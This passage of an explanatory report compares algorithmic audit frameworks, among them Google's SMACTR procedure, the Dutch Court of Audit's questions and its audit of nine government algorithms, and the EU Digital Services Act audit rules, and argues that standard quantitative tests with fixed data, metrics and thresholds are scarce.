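# Audit Frameworks for Algorithmic Systems and the Shortage of Standard Quantitative Tests

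## What an algorithmic audit is and what a standard test consists of

An algorithmic audit is an independent assessment of an algorithmic system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations and for the purpose of accountability. The systems range from a decision tree that sets the length of a benefit payment to face recognition software and large language models. Companies audit them to control legal and commercial risk, regulators to enforce the law, and researchers and journalists to find harms that the owner has missed or concealed. Lawmakers have begun to require audits of some systems, including hiring tools in New York City and the largest online platforms in the European Union. Auditors can choose among many frameworks, which are documents that set the stages, roles, questions and records of an audit. Few frameworks specify which measurements to take, on what data,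 or what result is acceptable, so two competent auditors can examine the same system and reach conclusions that cannot be compared.

This definition of an audit follows *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 341 academic audit studies along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. An assessment is independent if the people doing it are separate from the team that built the system, so a distinct unit inside the same company can qualify. The target has to be specific and identifiable, which excludes studies of hypothetical models that researchers trained themselves. Papers that measure fairness in the abstract are also excluded, because an audit has to inform a consequential judgement about a real system. The expectations can be a number, such as the American hiring guideline that no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths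 of the highest group's, but they can also be a list of ethical principles, so an audit can satisfy the definition without producing a single number. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA analysis software, still uses the definition in this form.

Auditors also differ in their ties to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, separates first-party audits by the company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by outsiders with no contractual tie. A widely cited third-party audit is the 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. In the survey, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors said they lacked necessary access to data or technical details, while no first-party auditor did, though each group had fewer than twenty members.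 Not everyone uses these terms in the same way. Birhane and colleagues distinguish only between auditors who have a contract with the company and those who do not, so the auditors whom platforms hire under the EU's Digital Services Act count as internal in their scheme. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls the same arrangement third-party auditing.

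### Auditing a process and testing behaviour

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, distinguishes three kinds of audit. Governance audits check whether an organisation has the right policies and has followed them. Empirical audits measure a system's effects through its inputs and outputs, and technical audits examine its data, code and method. One of the paper's examples is a system that moderates hate speech. A platform could pass a governance audit because its policy matches the law, it sends doubtful posts to human reviewers and it keeps good records. An empirical auditor could then set up fake accounts, post a mix of abusive, harmless and ambiguous messages, and find that the system lets through half of the abuse. Both results can be correct, because the governance audit checks whether the firm has arrangements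 for handling errors, not how many errors the system makes.

Something similar happened with Google. The US Federal Trade Commission often makes companies that settle privacy cases obtain an outside assessment of their privacy programmes. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, which draws on work by the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance during a period when courts ruled against it in cases that pointed to violations of federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a firm against its own goals rather than an outside standard, so the case is weaker evidence about audits proper, but it does show that a review of a programme can fail to reflect what the company's services do.

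Process audits, though, can find causes that empirical audits usually miss. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adopts a distinction between narrow audits, which probe outputs, and broad audits, which examine governance. It presents broad audits as more complete because they can trace bad behaviour to its causes in the organisation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concedes that empirical audits generally reveal that something is wrong without revealing why. An auditor who wants to know what is wrong and why needs both kinds of audit, but only the empirical audit needs a measuring instrument.

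### The six parts of a standard quantitative test

A quantitative test is standard when different testers can run it and get comparable results. Its designers have to settle six things beforehand:

1. The property measured: the quality of the system that the result is supposed to reveal.
2. The test data: the cases on which testers run the system.
3. The procedure: the steps, settings and tools that every tester uses.
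4. The metric: the rule that turns the system's observed behaviour into a number.
5. The statement of uncertainty: how far the number might lie from the true value.
6. The acceptance threshold: the value of the metric at which the system passes or fails.

A test battery is a fixed set of tests with defined data, procedure, metrics and reporting rules. It needs fixed data and a fixed procedure to make results comparable, but it does not need a threshold.

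*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to show how much judgement goes into the data, the metric, the uncertainty and the threshold. A test made up only of textbook cases would measure something easier than the intended property (part 1), even though that property, finding melanoma, looks obvious. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the evidence for it: the test covers the whole property and not just the easily measured portion, its scores track an outside criterion, and they agree with related measures but not with unrelated ones.

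Other properties are hard even to define. Fairness has numerous statistical definitions, many of which are incompatible with one another. ProPublica found that the reoffending score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, denied that it was biased but relied on a different definition of fairness, so more calculation could not have settled the dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises the same problem for an AI system's tendency to deceive or seek power, and concludes that existing benchmarks and audits often measure such abstract concepts poorly.

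The patients in the test data (part 2) have to resemble those on whom doctors will use the software. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in the training data and the test data. Stratifying by several characteristics at once requires a very large dataset. A developer who balances sex and ethnicity separately may still have too few Black women to measure how well the software works for them. If some of a patient's photographs are used for training and others for testing, the result may overstate how well the software will work on new patients.

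The procedure (part 3) is probably the easiest of the six parts to neglect, because readers of a report rarely see it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audits of safety benchmarks, which altered test items to see whether a benchmark measures what it should. They identified five types of failure in the testing pipeline that could produce a conclusion by themselves, without readers being able to tell from the reported numbers. When they applied a six-point check to their results, none qualified as confirmatory. The study covers only two models and five benchmarks, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

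An invented example shows how the choice of metric (part 4) affects a test's result. In a group of 10,000 people, 20 have melanoma. Program A always outputs "no melanoma". Program B detects 18 of the 20 cases but wrongly flags 300 people who don't have it.

| Metric | Rule | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all answers | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Recall | Cases found ÷ all true cases | 0% | 90% |
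| Precision | Cases found ÷ all alarms raised | undefined | 5.7% |
| F1 | 2 × cases found ÷ (alarms raised + true cases) | 0 | 0.11 |

The useless program has the highest accuracy. Program B has the highest recall, but recall doesn't count its 300 false alarms. Program B scores poorly on F1, which combines precision and recall, but that score alone doesn't show whether the problem is missed cancers or needless referrals. Choosing among these metrics means deciding how many needless referrals one missed cancer is worth, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some ethicists reject any such exchange rate.

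A standard test also has to define what its metric measures, because benchmarks can use the same name for different measurements. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, lists several that report an "F1" but differ in what they count as a positive case and in the unit they score. "Refusal rate" is even more ambiguous, because a high rate means that a model refuses harmful requests on one benchmark and harmless requests on another.

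Program B's recall of 90% is based on 20 patients. A conventional 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for 18 successes out of 20 runs from about 70% to 97%, which is why a test needs a statement of uncertainty (part 5). Machine learning testers often use bootstrapping instead, drawing many new test sets from the same data and observing how much the score varies. Researchers at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn that certain ways of computing benchmark metrics give invalid estimates of uncertainty. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose explicit statistical models that also estimate how difficult each test item is.

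If the acceptance threshold (part 6) is a recall of 85%, Program B passes on its point estimate but fails on the lower end of its interval, so the rule has to specify which of the two counts. The threshold itself also needs a justification. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check of high-risk patients, but that lower performance may be enough if it only assists family doctors who see the general population. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, and as of April 2026 they found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that defined "appropriate". They conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work across so many uses. Their argument is convincing against one threshold for everything, but much weaker against a common threshold for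 one narrow use, or against fixing the data and the procedure while leaving the threshold to someone else.

### The shortage of agreed tests

A financial auditor checks a company's statements against accounting rules, which are set outside the engagement and define what counts as revenue or debt. Auditors still use judgement, but two firms that audit the same accounts apply the same rules. Aviation audits work in a similar way. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) derives three conditions from aviation's certification audits: the auditors are independent and external, they follow a traceable process under a standard, and they gather evidence at the level of the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft.

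In 2022, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum interviewed 14 experts and held two workshops on algorithmic auditing. It found that outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, nobody could be sure which standards an audit should follow. It also found that an audit without commonly agreed standards could give only advice, not assurance. Assurance means that someone other than the client can rely on the conclusion. Some of the people the Forum consulted complained that existing standards were vague statements of principle and that auditors could test against very few of them. Audit-washing is the use of a weak audit to lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it. The German Marshall Fund likens it to greenwashing and attributes it to inadequate audits and to audits without clear standards, which give false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws.

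*Who Audits the Auditors?* catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work in the same year, and surveyed them. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38% of those asked used none of the ready-made auditing tools named in the survey. Three-quarters of respondents described regulation of AI audits as "not or barely present", and 1% thought it sufficient. The law should define what an audit entails according to 47%, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines without a definition. Cathy O'Neil, who ran the audit firm ORCAA, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow. Liz O'Sullivan of the firm Parity worried that a requirement to have "audits" would attract disingenuous businesses. Most respondents were American, and 56 auditors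 is a small sample, but 7% is low enough that sampling error hardly affects the conclusion that few auditors use a standardised framework.

Those figures predate New York City's law on hiring tools, which took effect in July 2023 and gave auditors one standard calculation. Groves counts that calculation among the law's few successes. She argues that an auditor needs a clear remit and a standardised test, but her 2024 report found that standardised tests for bias in different contexts were still missing. A year later, Verma and colleagues concluded more broadly that auditors lacked harmonised metrics, procedures and quality controls, and that existing frameworks were not aligned in scope, metrics or method. Their chapter synthesises other people's research and includes no new survey. One of the studies it relies on, a set of interviews with 35 auditors, found many tools available but not enough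 support for holding anyone accountable.

Researchers continue to propose new audit methods faster than they agree on existing ones. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, not only the model. Of these, 65.5% conceptualised or proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, and together they proposed more than 28 distinct approaches. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024 and excluded standards from the international bodies ISO and IEEE, so their review understates formal standardisation.

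Official guidance has since advanced mostly on procedure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers how to run automated evaluations but excludes the interpretation of results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method that each organisation uses to design an assessment for its own needs. This flexibility suits the variety of AI systems, but two organisations can follow the method faithfully and end up with different tests.

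By contrast, a second NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, offers developers common data, metrics and scoring, and runs their models on test data that the developers have not seen, according to a report on the news site Defense One (Wilson, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the first tasks are limited to image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

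## Two frameworks for the audit process: Google's internal audit and the Dutch Court of Audit

In January 2020, eight researchers at Google and one at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that counts Google among its partners, published a procedure for companies to audit their own AI products before launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) calls the procedure SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A year later the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines how the Dutch central government spends money and carries out policy, published a set of questions for auditing government algorithms. Both documents specify in detail what auditors should ask and record, but auditors have to devise any measurements themselves.

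### The five stages of the Google framework

The paper is a proposal, not a record of audits at Google. Its examples concern an invented consultancy, Company X, whose own principles are transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants a child abuse screening tool. Another, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., runs photo booths and wants the cameras to take a picture when customers smile. A dedicated team of Company X's employees audits both products during development.

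| Stage | What the auditors try to establish | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | What the product is for, whom it could affect and how, and which principles apply | From the auditors: an ethical review of the use case and a social impact assessment. From the product team: a requirements document and a statement of principles |
| Mapping | Who is building the system, how its parts fit together and how it might fail | A map of the people involved, a system overview, interview reports and a first analysis of failures |
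| Artifact collection | Whether the records that an audit needs exist | From the auditors: a checklist. From the product team: model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | How the system behaves when auditors try to make it fail | Test results and an ethical risk analysis chart |
| Reflection | Which principles a launch would endanger, and what to change | A final risk analysis, a mitigation plan written jointly with the engineers, a design history file and a summary report |

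The mapping stage includes interviews because engineers can each make a sensible decision, for instance about a dataset or a model's architecture, and together still produce a bad system. A model card describes how developers built a model, what they intend it for and how it performs for different groups. A datasheet describes a dataset in a similar way, including how its makers collected it. If these records are missing, the auditors can sometimes write them or make the product team do so. The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where US federal law requires manufacturers to document each step of a design. In the audit, it collects the documents from all five stages so that someone can later reconstruct why the company made its main decisions.

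Raji and colleagues specify who writes many of these documents, but not who has to sign them. An internal ethics board reviews proposed projects and records its views. Company leaders can review the mitigation plan before deciding whether to launch. The auditors have no veto. The paper also leaves open how a company should choose which products to audit.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Safety engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how a design could fail before customers use it. For each part or step, they write down what could go wrong (the failure mode) and what would happen as a result (the effect), and judge how much it matters. They often rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to decide which failures to deal with first. Aerospace, chemical and medical-device engineers use FMEA, but Raji and colleagues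 knew of nobody who had applied it to the ethical risks of AI products in production.

In their framework, the auditors start the analysis during mapping, drawing on published problems with similar technology, existing documents and interviews with the people who built the product. The resulting list determines what they test. They revise it based on the test results and complete it in the reflection stage.

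The photo booth looks harmless during scoping, since the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer. In the mapping stage, the auditors ask who it might exclude. The camera might not fire for autistic people who express emotion differently, people from cultures with other norms about smiling, or customers who want a serious picture. The failure mode is a missed or absent smile, and the effect is that these people cannot use the booth as others do.

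During artifact collection, the auditors then find a possible cause. Company X built the detector with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The set looks fairly balanced by gender, with 58% of the faces labelled female, but about 78% of the people are 45 or younger and roughly 86% have lighter skin. The model card lists a different risk, that someone will treat a smile as proof of a good mood. In the testing stage, the auditors try images designed to confuse the detector and find that it works less well for some under-represented groups. This puts the fairness principle at risk, and the use of faces, which are biometric data, puts the privacy principle at risk.

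In the reflection stage, Company X could retrain the detector on more varied faces, switch the smile trigger off by default, ask customers to opt in, and explain how it stores their pictures. It could then approve the product. The company might stall or cancel the child abuse tool, because false alarms could overwhelm staff and separate families, and misses could leave a child injured or dead.

The example shows why the analysis is useful, since a routine accuracy check on CelebA would probably not have made anyone think about autistic customers. The example is weaker as a demonstration of testing, because Raji and colleagues invented the detector and stipulate that it works less well for some groups. They don't say how much less well, or how large a difference would have been acceptable.

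### What the testing stage leaves to the company

Auditors must test whether the system complies with the company's most important values, choosing tests according to the risks in the FMEA. Raji and colleagues expect "high variability in approach" because the right tests depend on the organisation and the system. The main method they describe is adversarial testing, in which auditors write inputs meant to cause the failures they have listed. For the child abuse tool, they suggest running the model on varied user profiles and changing variables that correlate with race or income, to see whether it has learned biased associations. They do not specify the number of profiles, the data source, the metric or the size of difference that would count as bias.

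The auditors enter the results in the ethical risk analysis chart, where they rate each risk high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity. They judge severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews, and likelihood from how often the system failed during adversarial testing. That failure rate depends on how clever the test inputs were. If auditors write 50 inputs to confuse the smile detector and it fails on 20 of them, the failure rate is 40%, but a more inventive team might reach 80% with the same detector. Neither rate predicts how often the booth will miss a real customer's smile. Adversarial tests are good at finding failures, but estimating likelihood requires a sample that resembles actual use.

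Raji and colleagues are aware that a threshold is missing. They expect engineers to ask how similar a classifier's performance across groups has to be to be acceptable, and they note that safety engineering usually has a level below which a risk is tolerable. They write that similar standards "could be established" for ethics, but they don't propose any.

They also have reason to distrust numbers, because a metric can conceal a social harm that its designers did not think to measure. They therefore want auditors to record what the metrics leave out. They regard the choice between more false alarms and more misses as a question of values. As with the melanoma software, though, companies could make that choice differently and still share test data and a procedure.

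### The case for auditing from inside

Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors have better access than outsiders and can act earlier. An outside auditor can often only send inputs to a finished system and look at the outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Employees can inspect both. This fits the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, in which no first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access. Outside audits also tend to happen after launch, when the product may already have harmed someone, whereas an internal team can still change the design or persuade the company to abandon it. Internal auditors can also recommend changes to the organisation, and their documents can help outsiders who examine the product later. Proposals for external audits of AI developers would give outsiders some of this access.

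Raji and colleagues accept the objection that employees share their employer's interests. They say auditors should stay alert to their own biases and the company's, and that a fixed procedure helps establish the integrity of the result. They cite surveys on tax which suggest that companies respect audit findings more when the method is fixed and vetted. They also point to finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, where internal audits have helped control risk as part of a larger system of checks.

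The comparison with those industries is less reassuring than it looks, because an internal auditor at an aircraft manufacturer works to requirements that an outside authority enforces, while the auditors at Company X work to principles that the company chose. Critics found the same weakness in Google's privacy assessments, which measured the firm against its own goals. The tax surveys concern whether audited companies accept a finding, not whether the public should rely on it. Raji and colleagues don't claim that an internal audit can replace an external one, and their framework is much easier to defend as preparation for outside scrutiny than as a substitute for it.

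### The Dutch Court of Audit's questions

A public auditor does not have this conflict of interest, but it also needs a standard to audit against. National audit offices had few guidelines for judging whether governments used algorithms responsibly, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an INTOSAI Journal article for auditors. The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements either, so the Netherlands Court of Audit developed one in consultation with many government organisations. The Court published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) to help detect potential weaknesses in the use of algorithms. The Dutch edition, *Aandacht voor algoritmes*, includes a trial on three algorithms.

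The Court wanted auditors to be able to assess algorithms "in a consistent and uniform manner", according to the English text reproduced by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European audit offices. The Court also recommended turning the framework into practical quality requirements, which suggests that it did not think the framework's questions were precise enough to serve as requirements.

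The framework has five perspectives: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT management, and ethics. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the report on the Court's second study, lists all the questions. It has 8 on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy, and a long series on IT management. The Court covers ethics by linking seven ethical principles, such as human control over decisions and the ability to explain them, to questions under the other headings, so ethics has no separate questions.

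Each question in the Court's framework is tied to a risk. For the risk that predictions are poor, auditors ask whether the organisation uses performance indicators or metrics. For the risk that the metrics do not fit the algorithm's purpose, they ask whether the organisation has documented the model's quality. An organisation could answer yes to both with almost any metric and any score. Other questions concern the result itself, such as whether the data contain undesirable bias and whether the data and model lead to discrimination. An auditor would need a measurement to answer these properly, but the Court defines bias only as an undesirable systematic deviation for particular people or groups and does not choose among the competing statistical definitions of fairness.

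The emphasis on management is unsurprising given the sources of the questions. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Bronnen*, the source list on the Court's website, contains government rules for information security, the IT governance framework COBIT 5, the European Commission's ethics guidelines and legal studies, but no benchmark for accuracy or bias.

The assessors score an algorithm in three steps:

1. They judge each control, meaning each measure that the organisation takes against a risk, as effective, partly effective or not effective.
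2. They rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control makes the risk high by default, but the assessors can lower the rating because of the context or other safeguards.
3. They decide whether the algorithm meets the framework. It fails if the remaining risk is high on one or more of the important elements.

At least two people assess each algorithm, and the whole team then discusses the scores and checks them for consistency. The audited organisation sees the draft and can supply more evidence before the scores become final. These steps should keep one office's judgements fairly uniform. Another audit office could still reach a different verdict from the same evidence, because the Court sets no rule for how far context can lower a risk.

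### The audit of nine algorithms

In 2022 the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms in use by nine organisations. Three of them met it. One links number plates to addresses so that traffic fines reach the right person, another sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments, and a decision tree helps to judge whether people are medically fit to drive. The agency that collects traffic fines, for example, had a written agreement with the vehicle registry about the quality of its service, and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. The other six algorithms failed:

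| Organisation | Task of the algorithm | Main reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps to assess applications for housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps to assess applications for state pensions | Weak IT controls |
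| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias, no privacy impact assessment, weak IT controls |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No clear agreement with the supplier on responsibilities, no proof that IT controls work |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | No way to verify the supplier's software, no privacy impact assessment |

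The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This basic fault was the most common one, and it meant that someone without authority could have changed the rules for a benefit or damaged the records behind it. The Court had reported similar problems in government IT for years, so this finding is weak evidence of a problem particular to algorithms.

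The Court deliberately picked algorithms with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of misuse, so the result also doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient. It excluded algorithms that were no longer in use, which ruled out the benefits department's risk model. The department had stopped using that model in 2020, and the Dutch data protection authority had found its use of nationality discriminatory. The three algorithms that passed are all technically simple, while the two complex ones, for crime prediction and passport photographs, both failed.

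Accuracy plays a surprisingly small part in the verdicts. The assessors relied on documents, conversations and what they observed during those conversations. They also inspected the models, but the method did not include running them on test data. The report's summary chart covers twelve elements, including monitoring, bias, privacy policy and back-ups, but not the share of correct decisions. For the COVID-19 support scheme, the Algemene Rekenkamer notes that the Enterprise Agency had not analysed the differences between applications and awards, so nobody knew whether the agency was granting and rejecting the right applications. For a business owner, that seems at least as serious as poor access control, yet the report gives IT management as the main reason for the failure.

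The Court pays more attention to bias, but again does not measure it. In most cases the organisations had not checked whether their algorithms affected groups differently, and the Court said it could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms. For six algorithms, including the three that passed, it reports that the organisation used no variables likely to encourage discrimination, such as nationality or a proxy for it. An algorithm can still treat groups differently without such variables, as the Court itself points out about the police system. If officers watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the historical data will contain more crime from those places, and the predictions will probably send officers back there.

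Several organisations rejected some or all of the conclusions. The Court replied that its criteria came from existing standards and laws, citing its IT controls, which follow the international security standard ISO/IEC 27002. It had no equivalent standard to cite for the acceptable size of a difference between groups. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying. The state secretary for digitisation, the junior minister responsible, had asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the faults, and their assessments satisfied her. A failed audit led to promises of repair but did not oblige anyone to stop using an algorithm.

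### Dutch audits from 2024 to 2026

The Court does not seem to have issued a second edition of the framework, but it has continued to audit algorithms. It examines three a year in its annual audit of the ministries, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the state secretary to the lower house of parliament.

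For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, published in October 2024, the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), they reported 433 systems that they were using or had tested, including 120 in regular use. The organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half the systems, and only 5% were in the government's public register of algorithms. At three audits a year, the Court would need 40 years to audit each of the 120 systems in regular use once.

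In May 2026 the Court examined the police again. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its yearly audit of the justice ministry, covers iTrechter, software that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime. When a vehicle fits a profile, the software produces a hit, and officers decide from experience whether to follow it up. The Court looked at a team that patrols motorways and other main routes. The police did not record what the hits from this team's profiles led to, so it was impossible to tell how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result.

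The police did not have the data to calculate precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be right, which is one of the simplest metrics for such a system. This gap is more basic than a missing standard. The police consider tools like iTrechter very valuable at a time of growing threats and budget cuts, but without that data neither they nor the Court can show whether they are right. Officers adjusted the profiles based on experience, which could improve the profiles or merely reinforce the officers' own expectations.

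The Court also examined the algorithm that Dutch customs uses to enforce export controls on military goods and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Customs officers combine risk profiles with companies' declarations, and a hit normally leads to an inspection. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) reports that customs carried out 500 more inspections in 2024 than it had agreed with the foreign ministry, and 97% of those planned for the first half of 2025. These numbers show that customs did the work it had promised, but not whether the profiles selected the right shipments. Customs could test the profiles by also inspecting a random sample of shipments and comparing how often each method finds a violation.

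### Both frameworks against the six parts of a standard test

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a similar framework in June 2021. It lists questions and audit procedures under four headings (governance, data, performance and monitoring). It goes somewhat further than the Dutch questions by calling for performance metrics that are precise, consistent and reproducible. Agencies still choose the metrics and decide what level of performance is good enough.

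The table compares the other two frameworks with the six parts of a standard quantitative test.

| Part | Raji and colleagues | Netherlands Court of Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Property measured | Compliance with the company's own principles | Control of a fixed list of risks |
| Test data | Inputs and profiles that the auditors devise | None; auditors ask whether the organisation's data are representative |
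| Procedure | Adversarial testing, with no fixed steps | Fixed steps for scoring controls, none for running the algorithm |
| Metric | High, mid or low risk, from likelihood and severity | Effectiveness of controls and remaining risk, each on a three-point scale |
| Statement of uncertainty | None | None |
| Acceptance threshold | None | No high remaining risk on any important element; no limit for errors or bias |

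The Court's audit comes closer to a standard test. Its fixed questions and pass rule let the Court compare nine different organisations, while two companies that follow Raji and colleagues may start from different principles and never test for the same thing. But the Court could make that comparison only because it was assessing management, much as an auditor would under ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI. An auditor can ask the same question about access rights for a decision tree for pensions and for software that checks photographs, but can't test both on the same data, and an error rate of 2% would mean something quite different for each.

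A common quantitative test would therefore have to cover a much narrower range of systems than either framework does. Software that checks passport photographs is a good candidate. Trained officials could label a fixed set of photographs as acceptable or unacceptable. The set would need enough people of each age group and skin tone to compare how often the software wrongly rejects their photographs. The National Office for Identity Data told the Court little about how its software worked because the supplier had built it, but this test requires only the labelled photographs and the software's answers, not the supplier's code.

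## The EU Digital Services Act: yearly audits in which auditors choose the tests

The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own questions and sent its own staff to ask them. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an outside firm every year to check whether they comply with the law. The firm chooses most of the tests and bases its criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies.

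### Which services need an audit, and who does it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a service that reaches at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people, each month. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 23 platforms and two search engines that needed an audit in 2025. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). A new service's first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditors have a year from the start of that period to complete their report. The first audit of ChatGPT should therefore be ready by about December 2027.

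Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires companies to pay for their own audits. The audits cover every duty in that chapter, from handling complaints to reducing risks to society, and any voluntary codes of conduct the company has signed. The company has to publish the report three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

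The auditor can't sell the company consultancy or software work connected with the audited duties, and its fee can't depend on the result. It can be the firm that audits the company's accounts, and it can hire subcontractors with expertise in, for example, algorithms or fundamental rights. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that three large accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

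### What the 2024 regulation requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. They begin by estimating the audit risk, the risk that they will reach a wrong conclusion. It has three components:

- Inherent risk is the chance of a breach given the nature of the service and the duty. An app used mainly by children has a higher inherent risk under the rules on protecting minors.
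- Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct an error in what it reports.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditors miss the error as well.

Financial auditors often calculate audit risk by multiplying inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. If these are 50%, 40% and 10%, the audit risk is 2%. The regulation adopts the three concepts but sets no numbers, so each firm judges how low the audit risk has to be.

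For every duty, auditors must test the company's internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve changes to an algorithm. They must also carry out "substantive analytical procedures", which means analysing information such as system logs to judge compliance directly. Experiments on the system are compulsory only if the auditors have reasonable doubts or decide they need them. The regulation's preamble recommends tests for algorithmic systems, including simulations and adversarial testing, but under the binding article, an auditor who trusts the company's records can approve an algorithm without running it. Auditors must use representative samples and justify the sample size, but there is no minimum.

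The auditors then give each duty one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance have to explain why.

### Criteria for duties without a measure of success

Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing a report on time, but others are much vaguer. Article 35, for example, requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or minors. The delegated regulation requires auditors to assess whether the measures work, partly by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after introducing them. It doesn't specify what to measure or how much improvement is enough.

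The company fills part of this gap by giving the auditors, before the audit starts, a description of its controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditors base their criteria on these and define, in words or in numbers, how large a deviation must be to matter. For example, a platform might aim to review 80% of reports of illegal content within two days and manage 85%. If the auditor finds the platform compliant by its own benchmark but considers the target far too easy, the right conclusion under the regulation is "positive with comments", with the criticism of the target among the comments.

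Albert read all 19 reports from the first round and found that when auditors examined systemic risk, they mostly checked procedures, asking whether the company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Companies must also assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact". KPMG's audit of AliExpress, Deloitte's of Booking.com and EY's of Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of the three set a threshold for critical impact that an auditor could use to determine whether a particular launch had needed an assessment.

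### One recommender duty, two audit firms

Article 27(3) applies to recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what a user sees. A platform that offers several ways of ranking content must let users choose among them and change their choice at any time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first-round audits of this duty, which EY carried out for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG carried out for TikTok.

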